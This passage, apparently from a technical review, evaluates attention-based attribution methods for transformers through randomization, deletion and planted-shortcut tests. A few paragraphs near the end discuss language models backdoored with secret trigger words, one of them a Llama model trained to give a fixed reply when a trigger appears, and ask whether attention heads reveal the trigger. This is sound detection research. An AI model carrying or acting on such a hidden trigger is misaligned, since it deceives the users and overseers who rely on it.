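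*Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* includes a small version of the check. Its method, DAAM, multiplies the attention from [CLS] by the value vectors, weights the result by the positive part of the gradient of the class score, and sums the results across layers. The researchers chose six photographs that DeiT-small, a vision transformer with 12 layers, had misclassified. One was labeled "hatchet", but the model had answered "Greater Swiss Mountain Dog". The heat map for the model's answer highlighted the dog, and the one for the correct label highlighted the hatchet. The other five examples were similar. This shows that DAAM can respond to the class, but the researchers judged the maps by eye, and a match with the named object is evidence of plausibility, not faithfulness.

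With only two classes, passing the check may mean very little. If one class score is the negative of the other, switching the class reverses the sign of every gradient. Plain gradient-times-attention then gives every token the opposite score, and ranks the tokens by absolute value exactly as before. GAE gives a quite different picture, because it now keeps the products that it previously discarded. In the earlier three-token model, GAE gave token 2 a score of 0 and token 3 a score of 0.53. For the opposite class, the scores are 0.80 and 0. (Token 1 is also the output position in that model, so the identity matrix adds 1 to its score in both cases.)

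Running GAE once for each class shows which tokens push in which direction, and takes one more backward pass. Because GAE's explanation depends on the class, randomizing the head can exaggerate the method's sensitivity. If a random head merely swaps "positive" and "negative", the classifier still relies on the same words, but GAE may highlight completely different ones.

### Randomization tests on vision transformers

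Rollout can be almost unaffected by a model's upper layers because it multiplies matrices whose rows become more and more alike. GAE mostly adds its matrices, so it shouldn't have this problem to the same degree. Randomizing an upper layer also changes the gradients in every layer below it.

However, a heat map may not change completely when the model is randomized, even if the method works back from the score of the chosen class. *Playing the network backward* applied cascading randomization to ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer with 12 layers, using photographs from a test set of 565. It compared heat maps by rank correlation and by the directions of their edges. The maps of some methods kept part of their structure even after full randomization. A form of relevance propagation that holds the attention weights fixed had the highest remaining rank correlation, 0.454 in absolute value.

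In *qZACH-ViT*, Angelakis (2026) tested both plain rollout and a gradient-weighted version on a vision transformer with only two layers and about 250,000 parameters. The model was trained on seven collections of medical images, with 50 images per class. Angelakis randomized all the weights and compared the heat maps for 28 images, four from each collection, using four similarity measures. The table shows three of these measures.

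| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of top 10% of patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 1.000 | -0.130 | 0.141 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |

Gradient-weighted rollout completely failed the test by cosine similarity but passed by rank correlation. The fourth measure, a divergence between the two maps, was 0.0000, which also indicated failure. Angelakis attributes such conflicts to the smoothness of the maps. If all patches have nearly the same score, the cosine is close to 1 however they are ranked. For example, the scores 1.001, 1.002 and 1.003 have a cosine similarity above 0.99999 with the same scores in reverse order, but a rank correlation of -1.

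The scores were probably so even because of the model's design. It has no [CLS] token, so the method averages the scores over all positions. If the calculation includes the identity matrix, as rollout normally does, the matrix adds the same constant to every patch, and the small gradient-weighted entries add little. Rank correlation and the overlap of top patches are therefore the better measures here. Chance alone would produce an overlap of about 0.10, and gradient-weighted rollout's overlap was closer to that than plain rollout's.

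These results come from very few images, and some of the trained models had not learned much. The average F1 score on retinal scans with four classes was only 0.27, and a random network may not differ much from a trained one that scores so low. The model also has only two layers, so it can't be used to test whether rollout ignores the upper layers of a deep network.

The test of DAAM on DeiT-small is weaker still. The researchers randomized the linear layers in the attention modules from the top down and showed the heat maps at four depths of randomization. They concluded from the pictures that randomization had destroyed the maps, but they gave no similarity measure and didn't report how many images they checked.

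The randomization tests in *Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions* (2023) don't fill the gap because they use VGG-19, a convolutional network, even though other researchers apply the paper's method to vision transformers. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) doesn't fill it either. It includes two vision transformers among its 11 models, but none of its five attribution methods uses attention weights.

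### No randomization results on text

No one appears to have published a parameter or label randomization test on text for any of the three main gradient-times-attention methods: the plain product in the last layer, the version by Chefer and colleagues with relevance propagation, and GAE. The Oxford thesis tested rollout and average attention but none of these. GAE's formula and Angelakis's results for gradient-weighted rollout suggest that GAE would respond to randomization in an encoder such as BERT. They are less helpful for predicting its response in GPT-2, where the causal mask produced the most extreme results for rollout and average attention.

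In a test on text, the random heads should have weights of the same size as the trained head's, because GAE's scores depend on the scale of the output. The tester should explain both classes, so that a head that merely swaps the labels doesn't look like a large change. The tester could also compare the scores from each random head with norm-based attention weights. A close match would mean that much of the GAE heat map comes from the attention pattern and the lengths of the vectors, regardless of how the classifier uses them.

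## Does removing the highest-scored tokens change the output?

A deletion test checks whether the highest-scored tokens matter to the output by removing them and measuring how far the model's confidence falls. A randomization test can't show this, because it only checks whether token scores depend on the model's weights. Deletion results can be hard to interpret, though, because the model may respond to whatever replaces the tokens, even a gap, as well as to the missing words.

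### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and deletion curves

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of datasets for testing explanations of text models, define two measures. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class for the full text x, and let r be the highest-scored tokens. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

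Suppose a classifier gives "it is such a fantastic movie" a 0.95 probability of being positive, and an attribution ranks "fantastic" and "movie" highest. If removing these two words lowers the probability to 0.55, comprehensiveness is the drop of 0.40. If keeping only them lowers it to 0.90, sufficiency is the drop of 0.05. A good attribution should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

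Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can give conflicting results when a text contains more than one clue. In "a fantastic, wonderful movie", either adjective may be enough for a confident prediction. If so, an attribution that selects only "fantastic" has excellent sufficiency, but its comprehensiveness is close to zero because "wonderful" remains when "fantastic" is removed. Low comprehensiveness therefore doesn't prove that the model did not use the removed word.

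The experimenter chooses how many tokens r contains. DeYoung and colleagues either use the average number of tokens people highlighted in each dataset, or average the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens.

For images, researchers usually draw a deletion curve. They remove pixels in order from highest score to lowest and plot the probability of the original class against the fraction removed. The area under the curve summarises the result, and a smaller area is better. If the probability falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 over the whole image, the area is 0.5. If it does so over the first 20% of the pixels and stays at 0, the area is 0.1. An insertion curve starts with a blank image and adds the highest-scored pixels first, so a larger area is better.

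None of these numbers means much alone, because some models lose confidence quickly whatever an experimenter removes. DeYoung and colleagues therefore included random scores. These are their averaged comprehensiveness results for the five datasets on which they used BERT:

| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
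| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 0.036 | 0.077 | 0.213 | 0.029 |
| CoS-E (common-sense questions) | 0.080 | 0.124 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
| e-SNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 | 0.081 |

The attention here is a single layer on top of BERT and a BiLSTM, so the results don't describe the attention heads inside BERT. Attention did much better than random scores on film reviews, but on the other datasets it was ahead by at most 0.024. On sufficiency, where lower is better, attention scored 0.097 on film reviews against 0.330 for random scores, but it did worse than random on sentence pairs, with 0.583 against 0.487. The most plausible explanations of the film review predictions were also not the most faithful. Attention matched the passages that people had highlighted better than gradients or LIME did, but its comprehensiveness was the lowest of the three.

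LIME outperforms attention in this deletion test partly because it estimates almost the same thing the test measures. It runs the model on many altered copies of a text and fits a simple formula to the outputs.

### The first tests of rollout and flow

When Abnar and Zuidema introduced rollout and flow, they used a simpler form of deletion, replacing one token at a time, and called the results blank-out scores. The table shows the rank correlations with these scores next to those with input gradients. The averages for the verb-number model come from 2,000 sentences.

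| Compared with | Raw attention, layer 1 | Raw attention, last layer | Rollout, last layer | Flow, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank-out, verb-number model | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Gradients, verb-number model | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Gradients, DistilBERT | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

Rollout and flow clearly improved on raw attention from the last layer of the verb-number model, which is the comparison that Abnar and Zuidema emphasise. But raw attention from the first layer did almost as well as rollout in every row. In that layer each position still holds a single token, so the weights do belong to words. Rollout multiplies the matrices of six layers, yet its correlation with blank-out was roughly the same as that of the first layer alone. Only flow was noticeably better than first-layer attention, and only when the scores were compared with gradients in the small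 model.

Removing one token at a time also misses duplicate clues, as in the example with two adjectives. One of Abnar and Zuidema's illustrations avoids both this problem and the unknown-word marker. For "the article on NNP large systems" (NNP stands for a proper noun), rollout and flow gave high scores to both "article", the subject of the missing verb, and "systems", a distracting noun. Changing "article" to "articles" reversed the model's answer. This supports the high score for "article", and the altered sentence could have appeared in training. Changing "systems" to "system" would have tested the other high score in the same way.

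### Is it the missing word or the mask?

Most deletion tests produce inputs that are very different from the model's training data, which researchers call out-of-distribution. A classifier trained on complete reviews has no training examples like "it is such a [MASK] [MASK]", so its confidence may fall because the input is unfamiliar. Sara Hooker and colleagues argued in 2019 that this makes it hard to tell whether performance drops because the input is unfamiliar or because information was removed.

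Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this argument isn't quite strong enough. They point out that for a particular trained model, the cause of the change is clear, since the experimenter replaced some tokens and the output changed. They object instead that the size of the change depends on things nobody expects an explanation to reflect.

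They imagine a BERT model trained to label single words as positive or negative. Masking the word leaves only the mask as input, so a word's importance score is the difference between the model's output for the word and its output for the mask. The training data contained no masks, so the output for the mask depends largely on chance. Suppose two copies of the model, trained from different random starting points, both give "fantastic" a 0.95 probability of being positive. If one copy gives the mask 0.90 and the other gives it 0.10, the importance of "fantastic" is 0.05 in the first copy and 0.85 in the second, even though both learned the same thing about the word.

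How serious this is in a full sentence depends on the replacement. Hase and colleagues trained ten BERT and ten RoBERTa models on each of two datasets, SNLI and SST-2. They removed the same randomly chosen tokens in five ways:

- putting a mask token in their place
- preventing the model from attending to them
- cutting them out, so that the text becomes shorter
- setting their embeddings to zero
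- averaging the predictions over words that a language model suggests for the gap

Since the same words were removed each time, differences in accuracy should mostly come from how unfamiliar each kind of replacement is. Mask tokens and blocked attention lowered accuracy the least. Zero embeddings lowered BERT's accuracy on SST-2 by up to 10 points more than mask tokens did, and averaging over suggested words was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best option. Suggested words may also lower accuracy by adding new evidence for the wrong class.

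Better replacements reduce the problem, but Hase and colleagues recommend changing how the model is trained. For every text in a training batch, they add a copy that has the same label but keeps only 5% to 50% of the tokens. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average across six datasets, but it raised accuracy on texts with missing tokens by up to 22.9 points. The differences between types of replacement also almost disappeared.

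The new training also changed the results of deletion tests. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, LIME's comprehensiveness fell from 52 to 36 percentage points, presumably because some of the original score had come from the model's erratic responses to unfamiliar texts. On SNLI, the new training reversed the ranking of two methods. With an ordinary BERT, Anchors, a method that looks for a few words that nearly always fix the prediction, had better sufficiency than LIME (12 against 20, where lower is better). With the new training, LIME scored 27 and Anchors 31. Hase and colleagues tested no attention-based method, but their argument is not specific to LIME or Anchors.

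They also tested a search algorithm that optimises the score directly. It tries about 1,000 selections of tokens on the model and keeps the best. It beat LIME's comprehensiveness by up to 21 points. On a dataset of medical trial reports, the tokens it kept made an ordinary BERT 21 points more confident than the full report did. Such a selection scores very well on sufficiency, but it is hard to accept as the reason for the prediction on the full report.

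### Retraining, and training with masks

Hooker and colleagues' solution was ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It removes the highest-scored part of every input in the dataset, trains a new model on what is left, and measures the new model's accuracy. Because the new model is trained on inputs with these gaps, a fall in accuracy should reflect lost information. If accuracy falls no more than it does after random removal, the attribution has failed.

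Retraining solves that problem, but the new model may work differently from the one the attribution was meant to explain. If the original classifier relied on "fantastic" and ignored "wonderful", a classifier retrained without "fantastic" can learn to use "wonderful" and lose no accuracy, which would make a faithful attribution look useless. ROAR also needs attributions for the whole dataset and produces one result for all of them, as Hase and colleagues point out, so it can't check the explanation of a single prediction.

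Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, deal with duplicate clues by repeating the procedure in small steps:

1. Compute an attribution for every text and mask the highest-scored tokens, for example the top 10%.
2. Train a new model on the masked texts and measure its accuracy.
3. Compute new attributions from this model, mask the next 10%, and continue until no text is left.
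4. Compare the accuracy at each step with the accuracy after masking random tokens.

In the example, step 1 removes "fantastic". The retrained model relies on "wonderful" instead, so a faithful method now ranks that word first, and step 3 removes it too. Accuracy then falls, as it should when the method is faithful.

Madsen and colleagues applied this test, Recursive ROAR, to four attribution methods on eight datasets, using RoBERTa and LSTM models with an attention layer. They found that a method's faithfulness depends on both the model and the task, which they note contradicts earlier evaluations of attention. If they are right, attention can't be called faithful or unfaithful in general, and a good result on film reviews is little evidence of faithfulness on medical notes. The uneven results in DeYoung and colleagues' table are consistent with this. Recursive ROAR also takes a lot of compute,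 because steps of 10% require about ten rounds of training for each attribution method and dataset.

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) removes the need for retraining. Much as Hase and colleagues do, it fine-tunes a single model so that masked texts are familiar to it. It then runs the recursive test on that model, checking statistically at each step that the masked text is still in-distribution. An attribution counts as faithful only if performance falls below the level for random masking. The tested model is now the one the attribution explains, and the test works on a single text. However, the model has to be trained this way from the start. A classifier already in use would have to be replaced, and explanations of the new model wouldn't explain the original.

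### Do attention methods beat random scores?

The most thorough deletion tests of attention methods have been on vision transformers. *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) compared ten attribution methods with random scores in three models. Random scores often looked competitive by the usual measures, and they beat some specialised methods, including Chefer and colleagues' relevance propagation method.

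Wu and colleagues blame cumulative removal. In one photograph of a linnet, removing the top 30% of pixels lowered the model's confidence by more than 0.9 whether the scores came from a serious method, raw attention or a random number generator. After that, the order in which they removed the remaining 70% could make almost no difference. The direction of removal also affected how methods ranked, with Integrated Gradients the best when they removed the highest-scored pixels first and the worst when they removed the lowest-scored ones first.

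Random scores may have done well for a simpler reason. Wu and colleagues gave each pixel a random score, so removing the top 10% removes pixels all over the picture and damages every patch. Attention heat maps highlight whole patches, so removing their top 10% leaves most of the picture intact. Assigning random scores to patches would have been a fairer comparison.

Their alternative, SaCo, sorts the pixels by score into K equal groups, usually ten, and replaces one group at a time with the image's average colour, leaving the rest intact. It then compares every pair of groups. If the group with the higher total score also caused the larger drop in confidence, the difference between the two total scores counts as positive. Otherwise, it counts as negative. SaCo is the sum of these signed differences divided by the sum of their absolute values, so it runs from -1 to 1.

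Suppose three groups have total scores of 6, 3 and 1, and removing each one lowers confidence by 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1 respectively. Each pair of groups is weighted by the difference between their scores. The top two groups are in the wrong order, because removing the second lowers confidence more, so that pair counts as −3. The other two pairs are in the right order and count as 5 and 2. SaCo is therefore (−3 + 5 + 2)/10 = 0.4.

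These are the averages for ImageNet photographs:

| Method | 5 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Attention rollout | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Chefer and colleagues, with relevance propagation | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| GAE | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

Random scores had a SaCo close to zero, as expected, because they are equally likely to put each pair of groups in either order. Raw attention and rollout did only modestly better. With ten groups, multiplying last-layer attention by its gradient raised SaCo from 0.18 to 0.38, while combining all layers without gradients raised it only to 0.25. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' sign test, in which the same kinds of method did well on two other transformers.

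SaCo depends on the spacing of the scores as well as their order. If the three groups in the example had total scores of 36, 9 and 1, the ranking would be the same but SaCo would fall from 0.4 to 0.23. Wu and colleagues intend this because they think a larger gap in scores should mean a larger gap in effect. But many people use a heat map only to find the most important regions, so a penalty for uneven spacing is irrelevant to them. The four attention methods in the table rank in the same order for every number of groups, so the conclusion about gradients doesn't depend on that setting.

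### An audit of inspection systems

In May 2026, Jia, Zhao and Li tested models for factory inspection in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*. They trained a small 12-layer vision transformer to recognise nine defect patterns on maps of silicon wafers. They also fine-tuned a pretrained version to separate good products from defective ones in MVTec AD, a collection of photographs of 15 kinds of object and material. The table shows the area under the deletion curve when zeros replace the removed pixels. Lower values are better.

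| Method | Wafer maps | MVTec AD |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.093 | 0.656 |
| Attention rollout | 0.211 | 0.770 |
| Attention from [CLS], last layer | 0.367 | 0.857 |
| Random order | 0.480 | – |

RISE treats the model as a black box. It hides random parts of the image 4,000 times and gives a pixel a high score if the model tends to be confident when that pixel is visible. Rollout needs only one run of the model. (The figures for RISE and the random order come from one of three trained wafer models, for which rollout scored 0.221.)

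Rollout beat last-layer attention on both datasets, which is some evidence that combining the layers helps. On the wafer maps, it also did far better than a random order, and it kept its advantage over the heat maps of three other networks when Jia and colleagues used only images that all four networks had classified correctly. The MVTec AD results are harder to interpret because they come from a single trained model and there is no random order to show whether 0.770 is better than chance.

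RISE's win is less secure than it looks in the table. On MVTec AD, rollout scored higher on the insertion curve (0.855 against RISE's 0.792). When Jia and colleagues set RISE to hide smaller areas, its deletion score worsened to 0.989 and 0.914, much worse than rollout's, although they tested only 50 images. RISE also hides pixels by setting them to zero, as the deletion test does, so it has the same built-in advantage as LIME.

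The photographs in MVTec AD come with outlines of the real defects, which allows a separate check of plausibility. Rollout's heat maps overlapped with the defects more than the other three did, so an inspector would probably have trusted them most, even though rollout had the worst deletion score of the four.

Most importantly, rollout's score went from 0.221 to 0.693 when Jia and colleagues blurred the highest-scored pixels of the wafer maps instead of setting them to zero. This moved it from best to second worst of four combinations of network and method. They suggest that blurring leaves a compact defect partly visible, which puts a method that singles out small areas at a disadvantage. They prefer zeros because zero stands for the background outside the wafer, but they acknowledge that a wafer with background-coloured holes in the middle is also unlike anything in the training data.

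### Which replacement is the right one?

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) found the same instability on a larger scale in *Back to the Baseline*, a manuscript they posted in December 2025. They computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, using a convolutional network and a wide range of replacements, such as zeros, average colours, noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods changed considerably with the replacement, and was just as unstable in a vision transformer.

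Even the simplest possible model has this problem. Suppose the output is 3a + b, and the input has a = 1 and b = 5. The two features contribute 3 and 5. If zero replaces a feature, removing b has the larger effect, so the best attribution is one that multiplies each gradient by its input. Picard and colleagues prove that for linear models, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, RISE and single-feature deletion all give this best order. Now suppose the experimenter adds noise with an average of 0.5 instead. Disturbing a changes the output by 1.5 on average, and disturbing b changes it by only 0.5, so the plain gradient, which ranks a first, gives the better order. (Picard and colleagues say that the plain gradient gives the lowest deletion score here. Their noise is never negative, however, so it raises this output, and the plain gradient wins only if the test counts the size of the change.)

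Both rankings are valid. Replacing a feature with zeros tests what would happen without its present value, and using noise tests how sensitive the model is to a disturbance. What a deletion score measures therefore depends partly on the replacement, and methods whose formulas measure the same thing will tend to score higher.

Picard and colleagues looked for a replacement that removes information without making the image unfamiliar, but found that the existing ones that erased more of the evidence also moved the image further from the training data. Filling the gap with a realistic guess doesn't solve this. If a model recognises huskies by the snow behind them, an image generator will replace the snow with more snow, and the snow will wrongly appear not to matter. The same could happen with text if a language model filled the gap in "such a ___ movie" with "great".

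The insertion curve gave more stable rankings, but for a bad reason: about 80% of its score came from images that were still mostly replaced and therefore far from the training data. Most of the deletion score came from images close to the training data.

The paper proposes generating a replacement for each model by searching for an image that produces no activity in the layer before the output. This achieved a better balance than the fixed replacements. The images looked very different across models, which suggests that no single replacement can be neutral for all of them.

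### When is a deletion score informative about attention?

Deletion scores are safest for comparing attention methods with each other. Raw attention, rollout and GAE never hide part of the input, so none of them has the advantage of working the same way as the test. RISE does hide parts of the input, so its lead over rollout on wafer maps is less meaningful than GAE's lead over rollout in vision transformers.

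A random baseline should remove pieces of the same size as those the explanation removes, whether whole patches or whole tokens. A baseline that removes tokens in a fixed order, regardless of content, is just as useful. Rollout tends to rank a decoder's tokens by position, so removing its top tokens mostly removes the start of the text. If the start usually matters, as it would when each text opens with an instruction, rollout will beat random scores without identifying anything specific to the particular text. Removing tokens from first to last in every text would reveal this, and the comparison is worth making even with deletion metrics designed for decoders.

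Before testing any attribution, an experimenter can check the replacement by running the model on an input that contains nothing else. If a classifier is 98% sure that a text of only masks is positive, masks count as evidence for "positive", and masking a positive review will have too little effect. Picard and colleagues found that image models often gave confident predictions for inputs that contained only the replacement. The best remedy is to train the model with masks. If that is impossible, a ranking of methods is trustworthy only if it holds for at least two quite different replacements. Rollout's result on the wafer maps does not meet this condition.

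A good result under these conditions shows that the selected tokens jointly matter to the output, but not that they are ranked correctly or that each one supports the prediction. A faithful attribution can also get a poor result when the text contains duplicate clues, because the remaining clues can preserve the output after one is removed. Recomputing the token scores after each removal helps, but the experimenter doesn't know how many clues an ordinary text contains.

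## Do attention-based methods find a token known to decide the answer?

A planted-feature test checks whether an attribution gives the top score to a token known to decide the label. The test requires a model that depends on that token.

### Making sure the model uses the token

Adding a telltale word to correctly labelled texts doesn't guarantee that the word decides the model's answer, because the model could ignore it and rely on the rest of the text. Julius Adebayo and colleagues (2020) had a similar problem with pictures in which dogs and birds had different backgrounds. They expected a correct attribution to highlight only the background, but Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) found in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that a model trained on these pictures could also be accurate using the animals alone.

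They avoid the problem by changing the labels first. In a dataset with two classes, they keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise. If r is 0.5, the original words carry no information about the new label. A model that ignored the planted token would then get about 50% of 1,000 test texts right and would have practically no chance of reaching 97%.

A model can also use the absence of a token. If only positive texts contain a planted word, the model may classify any text without it as negative, and a heat map of that text has no planted word to highlight. Planting a different word in each class is safer.

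In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) enlarge the original dataset by 20% with altered copies of its texts. Planted tokens determine the label only in the copies, so the model has to learn both the real task and the shortcut. To pass the test, the model must be almost 100% accurate on new texts with the shortcut, and a second model, trained only on the original data, must do no better than guessing on them. Their models met both requirements, with accuracy of at least 99.7% for those trained with the shortcut and 50% for those trained without it.

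### The planted word in T5, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2

*Assessing the Interpretability of Large Language Models* applies the method of Zhou and colleagues to film-review sentences. It shuffles the labels, then adds the word "positive" or "negative" to the end of each sentence to match the new label. "The film was good" could become "The film was good negative". It computes seven kinds of attribution for each of eight models on 500 sentences.

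In four T5 encoders of increasing size, Integrated Gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP ranked the added word first in nearly every sentence, though LIME did somewhat worse in the smallest encoder. Plain gradients and gradient × input were mostly only slightly better than a random ranking. The two attention methods, rollout and average attention, fell between these groups. Rollout always ranked the word first in the second-smallest encoder, but not in the other three. Average attention did best in the smallest encoder and failed to rank the word first in the larger ones.

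Even so, the word was usually near the top of the attention ranking. On average, a reader would have had to go through 10% to 20% of the ranking to find it, and about 10% was the best possible result for such short sentences. The word often came second, which would be good enough for someone scanning a heat map, but it means that a token with no information about the label ranked first. That token could have been T5's end-of-text marker, if the ranking included it.

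The results were worse in other models. Neither attention method put the word first in BERT or RoBERTa. Average attention still ranked it fairly high there, but rollout did no better than a random ranking. (The thesis's version of rollout omits the identity matrix, so the standard version might do better.)

In GPT-2, both attention methods ranked the deciding word last. The causal mask makes them rank tokens roughly in input order, and the word was always at the end. If it had been at the beginning, both methods would probably have ranked it first, and GPT-2 would have looked like the model that attention explains best. Integrated Gradients did particularly well in GPT-2, so it was possible to find the word.

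The fixed position also makes the good results in T5 less convincing, because the attention methods may simply favour the end of a text in T5. Placing the word at random, as Bastings and colleagues do, would have ruled this out. There is also only one fine-tuned copy of each model, so rollout's perfect result in one of the four T5 encoders may be peculiar to that copy.

### A network that can only use "a" and "the"

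Zhou and colleagues tested attention in a BiLSTM with a single attention layer, similar to the networks in the 2019 dispute. They randomly labeled 12,000 beer reviews as positive or negative, then changed every article to "the" in the reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The network was over 97% accurate, so it must have been using the articles. But the articles received only 8.6% of its attention, hardly more than their 7.9% share of the words.

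In a second experiment, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label. Those in the other half were randomly set to all "a" or all "the". The first network trained on reviews with the informative articles in the first half attended only to those articles, which looked like a perfect explanation. Zhou and colleagues then trained ten more copies, but across all 11, the informative articles received only 15.9% of the attention on average, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points. When the informative articles were in the second half, they received 12.0% and the uninformative ones 12.6%.

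All these networks were about equally accurate, so the heat map depended heavily on the random starting point of training. This is probably because a BiLSTM can copy the information in an article to other positions before the attention layer, as Pruthi and colleagues' network did with pronouns. The attention layer can then collect it from almost any position. The result is strong evidence against reading the weights as word scores, but it doesn't show that the attention layer did nothing.

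### Choosing the right heads

Averaging over all heads can also hide the ones that respond to a planted token. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines models with a secret trigger word that changes their output, and reports that some heads gave the trigger much more attention than they did in clean models. In one example, the most important word shifted from "brilliant" to the trigger, "entirely". However, these heads were selected because they showed such a shift, and an auditor who didn't know the trigger would first have to find them.

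Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, offer a way to choose heads without knowing the planted words. They trained GPT-2 on film reviews in which one actor's name appeared only in positive reviews and another's only in negative ones. The names were in 0.3% of the training reviews, but inserting the misleading name into test reviews lowered accuracy by an average of 33 percentage points. They replaced the activations of one component at a time with those from a review with a neutral name, and traced most of the direct effect to a few heads in the last two layers.

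Their attribution method, Head-based Token Attribution (HTA), keeps only heads whose output clearly favours one of the two labels. For each position, it multiplies the head's attention weight by how much the vector at that position, after the head transforms it, would shift the score towards one label. This closely resembles gradient-times-attention, except that HTA counts only a head's direct effect on the output.

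The test used 1,000 positive reviews, each with either the misleading name or a neutral one of the same length. HTA and LIME distinguished the two kinds of name better than Integrated Gradients did. Both names were in the same position, so the causal mask can't explain the difference. Switching off the selected heads reduced the accuracy loss from 30 points to 6, which confirms that the model was using them.

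So attention in GPT-2 can help find a planted word when the method also accounts for which heads affect the output and what information those heads pass on. HTA still scores a position, not necessarily the word that started there. For the rating "4/10", it gave "10" a higher score than "4" because the whole rating was available only at "10". Eshuijs and colleagues designed HTA after studying this shortcut, so it may do less well on others. Neither they, Zhou and colleagues, nor the thesis tested GAE or attention flow.

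### Small choices can decide the result

Bastings and colleagues tested no attention scores, but their results show how much caution a single planted-token result requires. They used BERT and a BiLSTM on two sets of film reviews and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They planted three kinds of shortcut:

- a single token that gives away the label
- a token that gives it away only when a second token is also present
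- two tokens whose order gives it away

The table shows each method's precision on SST-2, meaning the share of the planted tokens that the method ranked at the top. For a two-token shortcut, only the top two places count.

| Method | BERT, single | BERT, context | BERT, order | BiLSTM, single | BiLSTM, context | BiLSTM, order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of vector | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
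| Gradient, mean of entries | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The methods in the first two rows use the same gradients and differ only in how they reduce a vector of several hundred numbers to one score. Even so, in BERT one gives near-perfect results and the other gives poor ones. Gradient × input is excellent at finding a single token in the BiLSTM but is the worst method for this in BERT.

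The Integrated Gradients row uses a mask token as the baseline for BERT and an unknown-word token for the BiLSTM. With a baseline of zeros, the method's precision for a single token in BERT falls from 0.71 to 0.29. With a baseline of padding tokens, precision rises to 0.79 on SST-2 but falls from 0.99 to 0.28 on the longer IMDB reviews.

Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, found an even weaker result for Integrated Gradients. They trained a Llama model with a billion parameters to give a fixed reply whenever the prompt contained a trigger word. Integrated Gradients, with blank text as its baseline, gave the trigger only 4% of the total attribution. Removing one word at a time gave the trigger 100%, but that method has an advantage here because removing the trigger stops the fixed reply.

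### Why the randomization test gives a different ranking

The thesis used the same fine-tuned models for its randomization test and its planted-word test, so differences between the models can't explain why the results disagree. These are the results for the T5 encoders:

| Method | Rank correlation after cascading randomization | Rank of the planted word |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients, gradient × input | Near zero after one or two layers | Little better than chance |
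| Integrated Gradients | Near zero after one or two layers | Nearly always first |
| Average attention | Gradual decline | Near the top, often not first |
| Attention rollout, larger encoders | No change until the last few layers | Near the top, but not first |

Plain gradients did better than attention on the randomization test but worse on the planted-word test. Attention also did better in a deletion test on the same T5 encoders, where removing the tokens it ranked highest lowered the model's confidence more than removing those that gradients ranked highest.

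The two tests check different things, so their results don't contradict each other. For example, plain gradients can depend heavily on the weights and still rank the tokens badly. Rollout can rank the planted word near the top despite being insensitive to most of the upper layers, if the lower layers already attend to the word or the method happens to give its position a high score.

Rank correlation is also poorly suited to these texts, because most of the ranks belong to words that the model had no reason to use. Suppose a sentence has ten tokens, and a method ranks the planted word first both before and after randomization, while the two orderings of the other nine are unrelated. The expected correlation is only 0.27. The ranking would appear to have changed almost completely, even though the planted word's rank, which is all that matters here, stayed the same.

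Part of the disagreement may come from how the thesis scored gradients. It attributes the rapid fall in the correlations to sign changes, so it probably summed or averaged the entries of the gradient vector instead of taking the vector's length. Summing or averaging worked badly for Bastings and colleagues too. The length finds planted tokens in BERT almost perfectly, but it seemed insensitive to a random classifier head in Zafar and colleagues' tests. The mean seems to be sensitive to a random head but bad at finding planted tokens. The scoring can't be the whole explanation, because even the mean had a precision of 0.41 for single tokens on SST-2, far above chance for sentences of about 20 tokens.

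### Are planted shortcuts too simple?

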